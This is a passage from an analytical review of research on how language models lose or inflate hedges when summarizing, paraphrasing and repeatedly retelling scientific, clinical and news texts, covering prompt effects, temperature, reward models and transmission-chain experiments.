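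Some differences in wording suggest that people are better than models at keeping specifics in a short summary. *Not too long do read* (2025) compares human and model one-line summaries of scientific papers. All but one of the models wrote summaries significantly longer than intended, yet the model summaries generally had fewer named entities for their length than the human ones. The comparison doesn't cover hedges, and named entities aren't the same as scope limits. But a summary with fewer specifics for its length seems more likely to lose the details that restrict a claim.

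Model-written text can sound less certain than human-written text. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that model-written explanations scored significantly lower for certainty than human-written ones, although the difference was smaller than on the other features it measured. The model-written explanations also presented less evidence and were harder to read. But they explained health information rather than summarizing a particular text, so they had no source hedges to keep or drop. A model that writes cautiously on average can still change a researcher's "may" to "does" when summarizing.

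## Why models drop hedges, and what reduces the loss

No single cause explains why models drop hedges. Shortening a text and rewriting it as news both tend to raise its expressed certainty. Models can usually identify a hedge when asked, and a model's assessment of a claim has almost no effect on how it rewrites it. Training on human preferences may contribute, though the evidence for that comes from question answering. The best-tested remedy is prompting the model to preserve uncertainty, but many changes in certainty remain.

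### Shortening and style

Cutting qualifiers saves words, so Belem and colleagues used a regression to test whether shortening explains why rewrites sound surer than their sources. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer, but news style still had an effect (coefficient 0.74) after they controlled for length, similarity in meaning and the model. If the regression was logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, that coefficient means about twice the odds of sounding surer. Many news rewrites also sounded surer without getting much shorter, which suggests that shortening doesn't fully explain the inflation.

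Saving space also doesn't explain which hedges disappear. In the video summaries that Wake and colleagues studied, formal hedges became more frequent per word, so the model must have either cut them less than the surrounding text or added new ones.

Models changed the certainty of more findings when prompted to write news than when prompted to paraphrase. The share of findings changed rose by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B, but by only 5 to 7 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 nano. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Scientists have" and chose stronger verbs, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's verbs and its "We find". These increases occurred even though the news prompt, unlike the paraphrase prompt, left models free to copy every "may" from the source.

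Belem and colleagues suggest that models may learn such conventions from their training text. Journalists often state findings boldly, whereas radiologists have established ways of expressing degrees of doubt. This difference could explain why models changed radiology sentences less often. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models put uncertainty into words, reports that the markers of certainty and doubt in training text vary by domain. But learned news style can't be the whole explanation, because models also changed the certainty of 38–64% of findings in plain paraphrases.

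The clinical results also suggest that style and audience affect whether models keep hedges. Du and colleagues found that handoff summaries for clinicians kept the right level of certainty more often than plain-language revisions for patients, even though only the summaries had to be concise. They suggest that clinicians expect hedged language, while models simplify or remove clinical nuance for patients. The scoring had trouble with everyday hedges, which may explain some of the gap.

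### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

Gemini 2.5 Flash can usually tell how certain a statement is, so a failure to recognize hedges may not explain why models drop them. When Du and colleagues asked it to label the certainty of short snippets, it was right 78% of the time when given one snippet and 80–82% of the time when given two to five at once. When asked to rank snippets by certainty, it put 86% of pairs in the right order but only 48% of sets of five, although random guessing would get a set of five right less than 1% of the time.

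In its handoff summaries, the same model kept the right level for only 46% of the conditions it included. Du and colleagues conclude that the problem probably lies less in recognizing uncertainty than in prioritizing it over brevity and fluency.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the test pointed the model to a single phrase and defined the levels. A model could classify every hedge it is shown and still overlook many in a document of several hundred words. Changing the prompt gives better evidence that models recognize hedges. When Du and colleagues told the models to preserve uncertainty, Gemini's figure for summaries rose from 46% to 63%, and it could hardly have followed that instruction without recognizing many of the hedges.

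A model might also recognize hedges without distinguishing between them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined how 13 models use hedges in their own answers to questions. They sampled several answers to each question, treated the consistency of those answers as the model's confidence, and averaged that confidence for each hedge. The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted from task to task.

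The order of the hedges was fairly stable across tasks largely because the rankings included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. These models distinguish hedged from unhedged statements more reliably than they distinguish "likely" from "possible".

This could explain why a model swaps one hedge for another, but such swaps are a small part of the problem. In the clinical benchmark, models presented uncertain conditions as definite 6 to 12 times as often as they presented them as more certain but not definite.

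### The model's own view of the claim

A model's agreement with a scientific claim, which may reflect its training data, doesn't seem to explain why it removes or adds hedges. Belem and colleagues asked models for their view of each claim, scored the answers from opposition to support, and compared the scores with the changes in certainty. The rank correlation was about −0.1, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one.

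The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against Belem and colleagues' other idea, that models default to wording they know from similar claims in training. A model can see a claim's usual wording many times without endorsing the claim, and the test measured only endorsement.

### Rewards for sounding sure

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on human preferences. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. If raters prefer answers without hedges, this process can train the language model to avoid them.

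*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of question answering by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, found signs of this. According to Belem and colleagues, the study found that a preference for words that strengthen a claim emerged after this kind of training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* adds that the reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with strengtheners, and gave statements with weakeners negative scores. Deleting "may" from a sentence produces the kind of plain statement that scored highest.

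*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar result. It put expressions of uncertainty in front of correct and incorrect answers and had several reward models score them. Ideally, a hedge would lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. All the reward models significantly favored incorrect answers stated directly, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

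These studies tested how models answer questions, where the model has to decide how sure to sound. When a model summarizes a text, the author has already decided that. Preference training may affect both tasks, but studies of question answering can't show that it affects summarizing. GPT-5.4's results also count against the simplest version of this explanation, because when it rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered their certainty twice as often as it raised it. A direct test would give the same rewriting task to versions of one open model from before and after preference training.

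Published abstracts offer some evidence from outside these experiments. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers, compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Ten common hedges fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. This is consistent with models removing hedges from researchers' drafts, but it could also reflect a change in what machine-learning papers report. *SciZoom* makes no claim about other fields.

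### Which instructions help

Peters and Chin-Yee found that a prompt telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). A third prompt, which told models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, for the six models that were given all three prompts.

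| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

The effect varied greatly between models. Asking DeepSeek for accuracy produced 41 more broad summaries, well above the "up to 15%" in the paper's discussion, while asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7 fewer.

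Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an analogy with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, though they note that this is untested. Another possibility is that the accuracy prompt led to longer summaries. One broad conclusion was enough for a summary to count, so a longer summary would have had more chances to include one.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the share of findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

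General instructions that didn't mention certainty produced most of that reduction, lowering the rates to 42.8% and 47.3%, but increases still outnumbered decreases by about as much as before. Adding the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases roughly equal, partly by making decreases more common. In paraphrases, increases fell from about 25% to 19% of findings, while decreases rose from about 18% to 21%.

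Someone who reads many summaries would therefore get a less biased picture, but any one summary would be almost as likely as before to misstate the author's certainty. Some of the remaining changes may be noise from the judge or too small to matter.

Du and colleagues got larger improvements when they told models to use only information in the source, avoid new diagnoses or interpretations, and keep hedged statements hedged. They call this a guarded prompt. The table shows percentages with the ordinary prompt and then the guarded one. The last column is the share of all original pairs of hedge and condition that kept both the condition and the right level.

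| Model and task | Same level, if kept | Stated as definite, if kept | Intact, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 43.3 → 62.5 | 41.9 → 24.6 | 23.9 → 42.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 45.6 → 62.5 | 38.1 → 23.6 | 22.8 → 39.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, summary | 44.4 → 56.2 | 37.9 → 29.3 | 23.7 → 33.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision | 33.6 → 43.4 | 45.0 → 40.1 | 11.0 → 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision | 39.0 → 46.1 | 42.7 → 37.0 | 18.1 → 22.3 |
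| GPT-OSS 120B, revision | 37.8 → 47.7 | 42.8 → 34.4 | 18.2 → 24.1 |

The correct level became 7 to 19 percentage points more common, with the larger gains in summaries. The models also included more conditions, so the guarded summaries may have been longer. In Claude's patient revisions, about 15 of every 100 original pairs became definite claims under either prompt, so the percentage in the table fell only because the revisions mentioned more conditions.

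Both prompts were evaluated with the same flawed labels and scoring, so the difference between them is probably more reliable than either figure alone. That difference may still be overstated, because a model told to preserve hedges may copy the doctor's exact words, which the scoring would detect more easily than an equally faithful paraphrase.

The evidence doesn't show that general requests backfire and specific ones work. "Do not hallucinate" is about as general as Peters and Chin-Yee's request to avoid inaccuracies, and Belem and colleagues found less distortion with general instructions. The guarded prompt also mixed general and specific instructions, so we can't tell from its results how much the words about hedges contributed.

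Differences in what the researchers measured probably matter more. Peters and Chin-Yee's coding largely tracks the change from past to present tense. Few people would call that change an inaccuracy, so asking a model for accuracy would do little to prevent it. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why most of the models did worse with it. The models were also older, and the table shows how differently two models can respond to the same wording.

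The safest advice is to name each thing the summary should preserve. For example, a prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* instructs the model to write "may be associated with" instead of "causes" where the source does, to include the limitations the authors acknowledge, and to keep sample sizes and confidence intervals. This covers caveats and some scope limits as well as hedges. But the prompt explicitly warns only against strengthening claims, and a model could overcorrect and make some too weak.

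### Temperature

Two studies found opposite effects of lowering the temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. At that ratio, a model with broad conclusions in half of its summaries at 0.7 would have them in about 19% at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend 0 for high-stakes summaries. But when Belem and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, certainty distortion in scientific rewrites rose by 9–20% across models, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

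Both results could be right, because the effect of a temperature of 0 depends on the task. At that setting, a model consistently chooses the most likely wording. For a summary of an abstract, that wording may stay close to the source and keep its past tense. For a news story, or a paraphrase that mustn't copy phrases, it may be a familiar, assertive phrase that a higher temperature would sometimes replace with a more cautious one. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different models and measures.

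The result at temperature 0 shows that certainty distortion isn't just a product of random word choice. It also means people shouldn't expect a low temperature to preserve hedges, even if it helps with scope.

### Newer and larger models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models overgeneralized more than older ones at most of the companies they tested. Broad summaries became more common from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 and from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among OpenAI's models, they became more common up to ChatGPT-4o, then less common with ChatGPT-4.5.

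Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers' efforts to make models more helpful favor confident, widely applicable statements, or that new training disrupts skills a model has already learned. They see some support for the first explanation in ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, which they expected to overgeneralize less than a finished product. One preview model is very weak evidence, since it may have differed from ChatGPT-4o in many other ways.

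How the researchers accessed the models may explain part of the trend. They used most of the newer models through chat websites, where companies can add hidden instructions, and several of the older ones through programming interfaces. That difference can't explain the rise for LLaMA, because they used both versions through a programming interface at a temperature of 0.7.

Larger models don't reliably preserve certainty either. In Belem and colleagues' news test, the larger Claude models changed certainty less often, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. On radiology paraphrases, all three Claude models changed the certainty of 27–29% of sentences. OpenAI's mid-sized model changed 11%, compared with 26% for the smallest and 19% for the largest.

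These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the larger Claude and Gemini models were also newer versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed fewer radiology sentences than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (19% versus 24%), but raised certainty in about 15% of them, as the smaller model did. Nearly all of its improvement came from lowering certainty less often.

Claude did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates for news in Belem and colleagues' study. The two studies tested different Claude models, and the number of broad summaries rose from one Claude model to the next in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The studies also measured different things. Peters and Chin-Yee would count a summary as restricted if it kept the past tense and the sample, even if it changed "may have helped" to "helped".

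The task probably matters most. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the middle of the five models on plain scientific paraphrases, and it was close to the other two models that Du and colleagues tested on clinical summaries. It did poorly mainly on news, where the instruction to write like a journalist affected it more than it affected any other model. It also improved the most with the guarded prompt in clinical summaries. Perhaps this model follows instructions about style and priorities more closely than the others do.

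### Remedies beyond the prompt

A second model could check each claim in a summary against its source and trigger a new version when the certainty differs. Belem and colleagues propose this but did not test it. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of distortion, all three of three attempts would be distorted only about 6% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model would probably distort the same difficult sentences each time. At a temperature of 0, the new version would also be nearly identical to the old one unless the prompt changed.

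The check would make mistakes, as Belem and colleagues' judge did even on pairs with deliberate changes. If the same judge corrected the summaries and then scored them, it would miss the same errors both times, so a fair test would need people or a different judge to do the scoring.

Another approach is to record the uncertainty separately from the prose. For the sleeping pill trial, a record could have separate fields for the claim, the exact hedge ("may have"), the people studied and the dropouts. A program could then check that no field was empty and that the quoted hedge appeared in the source.

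The snippet test by Du and colleagues comes close to testing one such field, since the model had to quote the phrase that showed how certain the condition was. It identified the right level of certainty 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the conditions it kept in a guarded summary. Short snippets were easier to work with, so a separate field may not explain the whole difference. Storing the quotation itself would avoid having to choose between neighboring levels. The field would help only if whoever wrote the final digest used it.

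Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers add a hidden instruction to users' prompts telling models to report findings in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends heavily on tense. But it wouldn't help models keep hedges, because "the drug helped" expresses no more doubt than "the drug helps".

Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can change how a model hedges. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often each answer was contradicted by the others. They then added a hedge to match the level of agreement, such as "possible" for about 50% or "likely" for about 60%, and trained the model on the hedged answers.

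Their measure of how well hedges match the model's own confidence is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relation. This training raised the score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting it to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and the share of correct answers fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

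The target would be wrong for summaries, though. If all ten answers agreed that a drug works, the method would teach the model to call that certain, even when the source paper says that the drug "may" work. The training examples would instead need hedges that match the source. Belem and colleagues and Du and colleagues both suggest such training, but neither group tried it.

They also suggest rewarding models for preserving certainty, and the details of such a reward would matter. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, has a penalty that works in the opposite direction:

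> R ← R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − f))

Here R is the reward, n is the number of phrases such as "possibly" and "appears", and f is a free allowance that grows with the length of the caption. Each phrase beyond the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%, and five extra phrases cut it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop a model from earning a high score by hedging everything, which is sensible. But a summarizer trained this way could lose reward for faithfully reporting a cautious paper.

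The correction tested in *One Bias After Another* could cause the opposite problem in a summarizer, adding doubts the author never expressed. It significantly reduced the bias against uncertain answers in all the reward models, but partly by increasing their preference for uncertainty in general. A suitable reward would compare each claim with its source and penalize any increase or decrease in certainty.

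## What repeated retelling does to hedges

When models retell a text many times, most of the damage to its hedges comes early, often in the first retelling, and the level of certainty then tends to settle. Radiology sentences are a partial exception, since one model had inflated the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. How much hedging is lost over repeated retellings depends heavily on the instruction the model is given. The closest experiment with people didn't track hedges, so it can't show whether people would do better.

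### People summarizing summaries

In a transmission chain, each intermediary sees only the previous one's version, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) credits the design to Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932). Ghafouri and Ferrara cite Bartlett, along with Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), for the finding that retelling makes content simpler and more alike.

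They add that expressed uncertainty fades with repetition, but the studies they cite for this are about something else. One, from 2020, is titled *Repetition increases perceived truth even for known falsehoods*. Even if people believe a claim more after hearing it several times, that doesn't show that anyone dropped a "may" when passing it on.

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, ran a human experiment much closer to the model studies. They chose 16 widely discussed abstracts from the New England Journal of Medicine, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. Online workers shortened each abstract in steps, from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64. After the first step, each worker saw only the previous worker's summary. Each abstract went through eight of these chains.

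Even the shortest summary, at sixty-four characters, has room for a hedge, though including one leaves less space for everything else. For example, "Coffee drinkers who don't smoke may have a lower risk of death" is about that long.

Each worker in a chain like this has less room than the last and also inherits the last one's mistakes, and both can distort the text. To separate these effects, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had other workers summarize the original abstract directly at each length. Any extra distortion in the chains should then come from passing the text along, not from shortening it.

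The researchers broke each abstract into short statements about the participants, the intervention, the outcomes and the conclusion. Three workers judged whether each summary captured a statement in full, captured only its essence, left it out or contradicted it. The three disagreed in a third of cases, and the researchers reviewed all the judgments themselves.

Retelling harmed conclusions most. The paper's introduction reports that, for a given length, the chains represented the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. The results section gives a gap of more than 15 points for conclusions captured in full. Among the statements that survived in full at 64 characters, conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries, while statements about participants made up 29% and 14%, respectively.

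One abstract described a study of coffee drinking in about 400,000 people. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death before the researchers adjusted for smoking and other factors, and a lower risk afterward. In one chain, the difference between these two results became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion. When a finding depends on a qualification, as it did here, losing the qualification can change the finding as well as make it sound more certain.

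When workers started from the best summary of the previous step, their summaries preserved most kinds of information at least as well as direct summaries did. A clear 500-character version is easier to shorten than a 2,000-character abstract full of jargon. But even these summaries preserved the conclusion and the main description of the intervention less well than direct summaries did.

Among workers who summarized the abstracts directly, those who scored in the top quarter on a quiz about the topic lost significantly fewer facts than those in the bottom quarter. In the chains, the difference in facts lost was not significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that earlier workers had already introduced errors that knowledge of the topic couldn't undo.

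The study had no category for hedges. If a summary changed "was inversely associated with" to "reduces", a worker could have marked the statement as captured in full, as missing some detail or as contradicted. The results show that people in a chain lose the conclusion of a medical abstract, but not how often they keep the conclusion and drop its hedges.

### One hundred retellings by a model

Ghafouri and Ferrara passed their news story about library renovations through a chain of 100 steps, and ran it 100 times. Every step used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier steps and the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

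On average, 8.8 of the 26 marked elements (34%) remained at the end. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The half-life in the table is the number of steps after which an element had a 50% chance of remaining.

| Elements | Present after 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 100% | Over 100 steps |
| Organization, sum of money, quantities | 50% or more | Over 100 steps |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 25–50% | 7–57 steps |
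| Percentages, quotations, duration | Under 25% | 1–3 steps |
| Hedges, claims | Under 25% | 1 step |

A half-life of one step means that about half the hedges were gone after the first retelling. The finding is therefore more about what this model leaves out in a single retelling of a news story than about long chains. It is also based on only two phrases in one article.

Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the result as a sign of certainty inflation, arguing that the hedges disappeared while the assertions they modified often survived. The table gives little support for this. The hedge "likely to increase" comes from a sentence in which a councilman also calls the timeline unrealistic, and "acknowledged concerns" comes from a sentence about the mayor and competing priorities. The researchers marked the unrealistic timeline and the competing priorities as claims, and claims disappeared as fast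 as hedges.

The simplest explanation is that the model often dropped most of each sentence at once. The details that lasted longest, such as the city's name and the $4.7 million, had no hedge in the original story. A reader of the final version often wouldn't learn that anyone had objected to the plan, which is a serious omission. But the study doesn't show that the model kept the councilman's prediction and made it sound certain.

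The study also lacks the control that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used. The story shrank from 195 words to about 50, so much of the loss could come from shortening and not from repetition. The final versions had more marked elements per 100 words than the original, about 18 compared with 13. Asking Gemini for a 50-word summary of the original story would show how much the other 99 steps contributed. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 34% whether a chain is worse than one very short summary.

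After the last step, Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model rewrite the text for a human reader, and the average number of elements went from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had only the shortened version to work from, so it could have restored a missing hedge only by guessing.

### Convergence to a middle level of certainty

A text can lose particular hedges without becoming emphatic overall. To see how assertive a text ends up, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short passage on artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from one that called the link "speculative" to one that called it "mathematical fact". They ran each version through 100 chains of 100 steps and scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10 at the start and at every tenth step.

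The ten versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4. The four hedged versions gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60. The average gap between the more cautious half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so a reader of the final text could hardly tell whether the source had been tentative or certain.

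The endpoint isn't especially confident. It is just above 4.1, the highest starting score among the four hedged versions. The least tentative of those four stated that replacing sugar "typically" reduces calorie intake and "often" contributes to weight control. If a chain turns a speculative link into a claim like that, it presents an unknown effect as a usual one, even though the wording never sounds boastful.

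Ghafouri and Ferrara describe 4.4 as a default level of certainty that emerges regardless of the source's level. But they used only one topic, so 4.4 could be how firmly Gemini would state this particular claim. Belem and colleagues found that a model's view of a claim had almost no relation to how it changed the certainty in one rewrite, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out over 100 steps. A better test would include a well-established claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, and a claim that is probably false. If all the claims ended near 4.4, the case for a default would be much stronger.

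The ten versions also differ in their factual claims, although the researchers intended these to be the same. The most cautious version says that replacing sugar might reduce calories. The seventh says that it causes weight loss, and the tenth that sweeteners "have eliminated the need for sugar entirely". A model could make the tenth version less assertive by leaving out its most extreme claim, without softening the rest. The fact that hedged versions became more assertive is more informative here, since few research reports resemble the tenth version.

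They also infer that the model penalizes overclaiming more than excessive caution, because the most assertive texts moved further. But the highest starting point was 2.8 points above the endpoint and the lowest was 2.0 below it, so the most assertive texts would move further by about this much if every text ended in the same place.

The length of the chain is a bigger problem for anyone applying this result. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a medical paper that reaches a tweet in three steps, through a press release and a newspaper article. The first score Ghafouri and Ferrara report after the start is at step 10. Chains of AI agents may be longer than chains of journalists, but the published scores don't show how certainty changes in the first few retellings.

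### Trade-offs and minor arguments

Some caveats last much longer than the two hedges in the library story. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a balanced text about how organizations use personal data, with three points of view and a closing paragraph on the trade-offs between them. The trade-offs appeared in all the texts at the start and were still in 59% after 100 retellings.

Ordinary caveats probably survive retelling less well than that figure suggests. The trade-offs were arguably the main point of the text, and the closing paragraph stated them in several ways, including that "no single approach eliminates costs entirely". A sentence about dropouts near the end of a trial report is neither the main point nor repeated.

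Other signs of balance declined more. The researchers found that an average of 0.91 of the three points of view remained. Words that signal balance, such as "however" and "on the other hand", fell from 3.39 to 1.24 per 100 words. The researchers counted viewpoints by keyword, so they would miss any that the model had reworded, but both measures fell.

The model also tended to turn disagreements into frameworks. Where the source had "one perspective" and "a second perspective", later versions increasingly had pillars, principles and numbered lists. Such a list can include every consideration without showing that people disagree. This matters for dissents because a reader who sees "three factors to balance" may not realize that anyone thinks the balance is wrong.

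Another of their experiments suggests why caveats might get lost next to a striking finding. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about housing and four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university, then sent each argument through chains either alone or with the other three on its topic. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key phrases when alone but only 14% when sent with the others. For the free-speech argument, the share rose from 18% to 27%.

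Arguments that the researchers classed as weak lost an average of 15 percentage points from competition, while strong ones lost 3. With only eight arguments, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The arguments were also about policy, not the limitations of a study. The finding may still apply to caveats, because a caveat always shares a text with the claim it qualifies, and the claim is usually more interesting.

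### Does the loss compound?

Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains, which are closer to how most text circulates. Each of five models paraphrased a sentence and then its own paraphrase, up to five times in all. The judge compared every version with the original, so the results show the total change.

For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, after which both increases and decreases in certainty levelled off. For radiology sentences, decreases stayed roughly flat, below 15% for every model except LLaMA 3.3 70B, but increases kept growing. The share of inflated sentences rose by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase, depending on the model. The 20% and 40% mentioned above are for Claude Haiku 4.5.

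Doubling in five steps is a large effect, but it is smaller than one might expect from a 20% error rate. If every paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of inflating a sentence, and the inflation were permanent, the share inflated after five would be:

> 1 − (1 − 0.20)⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 0.67

With an independent 20% chance at each step, the total after five paraphrases would be 67%, compared with the 40% that Belem and colleagues observed. The total would already be 49% after three. To end at 40% after five, each step would need a chance of only about 10%.

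The first paraphrase left 20% of the sentences inflated, and the next four together raised that to 40%. Each of those four steps inflated a net average of about 7% of the remaining uninflated sentences, roughly a third of the initial rate.

One likely reason is that some sentences are much easier to inflate than others. Suppose half of them had a 40% chance of being inflated at every step and the rest had none. The first paraphrase would inflate 20% of all sentences, as before, but five paraphrases would inflate only 46%. Most of the vulnerable sentences would be inflated early, leaving mainly sentences the model would never inflate. The even split is invented, but any large difference in vulnerability would slow the growth.

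Reversals would slow it too. A model might change "may" to "is" in one paraphrase and write "appears to be" in the next, so the sentence would no longer count as inflated. Errors by the judge could also contribute. If the judge wrongly flags inflation in a few percent of pairs, those errors raise the figure after one paraphrase, but they don't accumulate over the chain because the judge compares each version with the original separately.

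### Why certainty can settle

Perez and colleagues offer a simple way to describe settling. They fit a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the initial text. The line has an intercept I and a slope s. If the slope is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text toward the same value, which they call an attractor:

> l = I / (1 − s)
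>
> x after k rounds = l + sᵏ · (x at the start − l)

Here x is the property and l is the attractor. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the attractor by the slope, s. Perez and colleagues define the strength of the attractor as 1 − s, so a strength of 1 means that one round removes all trace of the starting value. Ghafouri and Ferrara's gap shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which implies a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92 over the whole chain.

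Perez and colleagues treat a chain of 50 steps as one round, but the same algebra can describe single steps if the relationship stays the same at every step. The table uses two invented slopes to show how a text that starts at 2.4 on the assertiveness scale would move toward 4.4.

| Retellings | Slope of 0.2 per step | Slope of 0.8 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
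| 3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With a slope of 0.2, certainty rises mostly in the first retelling and then nearly levels off, whereas with a slope of 0.8 it is still rising toward the same value after five. Belem and colleagues' science and radiology results could therefore come from the same process running at different speeds. Five paraphrases are too few to tell whether certainty would also have levelled off in radiology.

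A model's preference for its own wording could produce such an attractor. Once the model had rewritten a sentence in its preferred style, it would be less likely to change it again. This would explain why both increases and decreases in certainty levelled off in the science chains. However, the formula describes averages, and an average can stay constant while the certainty of individual sentences continues to rise and fall.

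Belem and colleagues suggest that the models had more hedges to delete in the radiology sentences. They counted 4.84 markers of certainty or doubt per 100 words in those sentences and 1.54 in the scientific ones. A 25-word sentence would average about 1.2 markers in radiology and 0.4 in science. A radiology sentence with two hedges can lose one in one retelling and the other in a later one, but a scientific sentence with only one has none left after the first deletion. They say that this doesn't establish the cause.

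The ban on copying phrases, which applied only to the science paraphrases, may also have mattered. It puts every hedge at risk in the first step, whereas a model allowed to copy can keep a hedge for several steps before losing it. Running both sets of sentences with both prompts would separate the effect of the ban from that of the number of hedges.

### How much depends on the instruction

Perez and colleagues directly tested how the instruction given to a model affects repeated retelling. They ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, but not certainty.

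Texts converged most when models were asked to continue them, less when asked to take inspiration from them, and least when asked to rephrase them. When the researchers varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, more freedom again led to stronger convergence. "Share the important parts" is freer than "rephrase", because it leaves the model to decide what is important. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains may therefore converge more than chains of careful paraphrases would.

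The results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them, so repetition doesn't always shrink a text as it did the library story. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine. Likewise, the model that best preserves hedges in one summary may not be the best at preserving them through a chain of summaries.

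Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. They split the results into small factual claims and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each one against the original. The models preserved more facts when told not to add, omit or modify any details than when only asked for a translation.

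One example shows how a detail can survive while its meaning changes. A news item reported that a court had fined a lorry driver whose load fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 translations through Thai, a small car "received a compensation of $50,000" after a rock hit it. The car's value had become a payment. A simple check for "50,000" would miss this change, so element counts may overstate how well sums of money survive.

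Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The texts kept losing facts, with no clear sign of levelling off by the end. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains plateaued early, perhaps because a rephrased article keeps most of its length and so has more details left to get wrong. Chains that combined different models lost more than chains of a single model. Mixing models had a less consistent effect in translation, where two models together did worse than either one with French but fell between the two with Thai.

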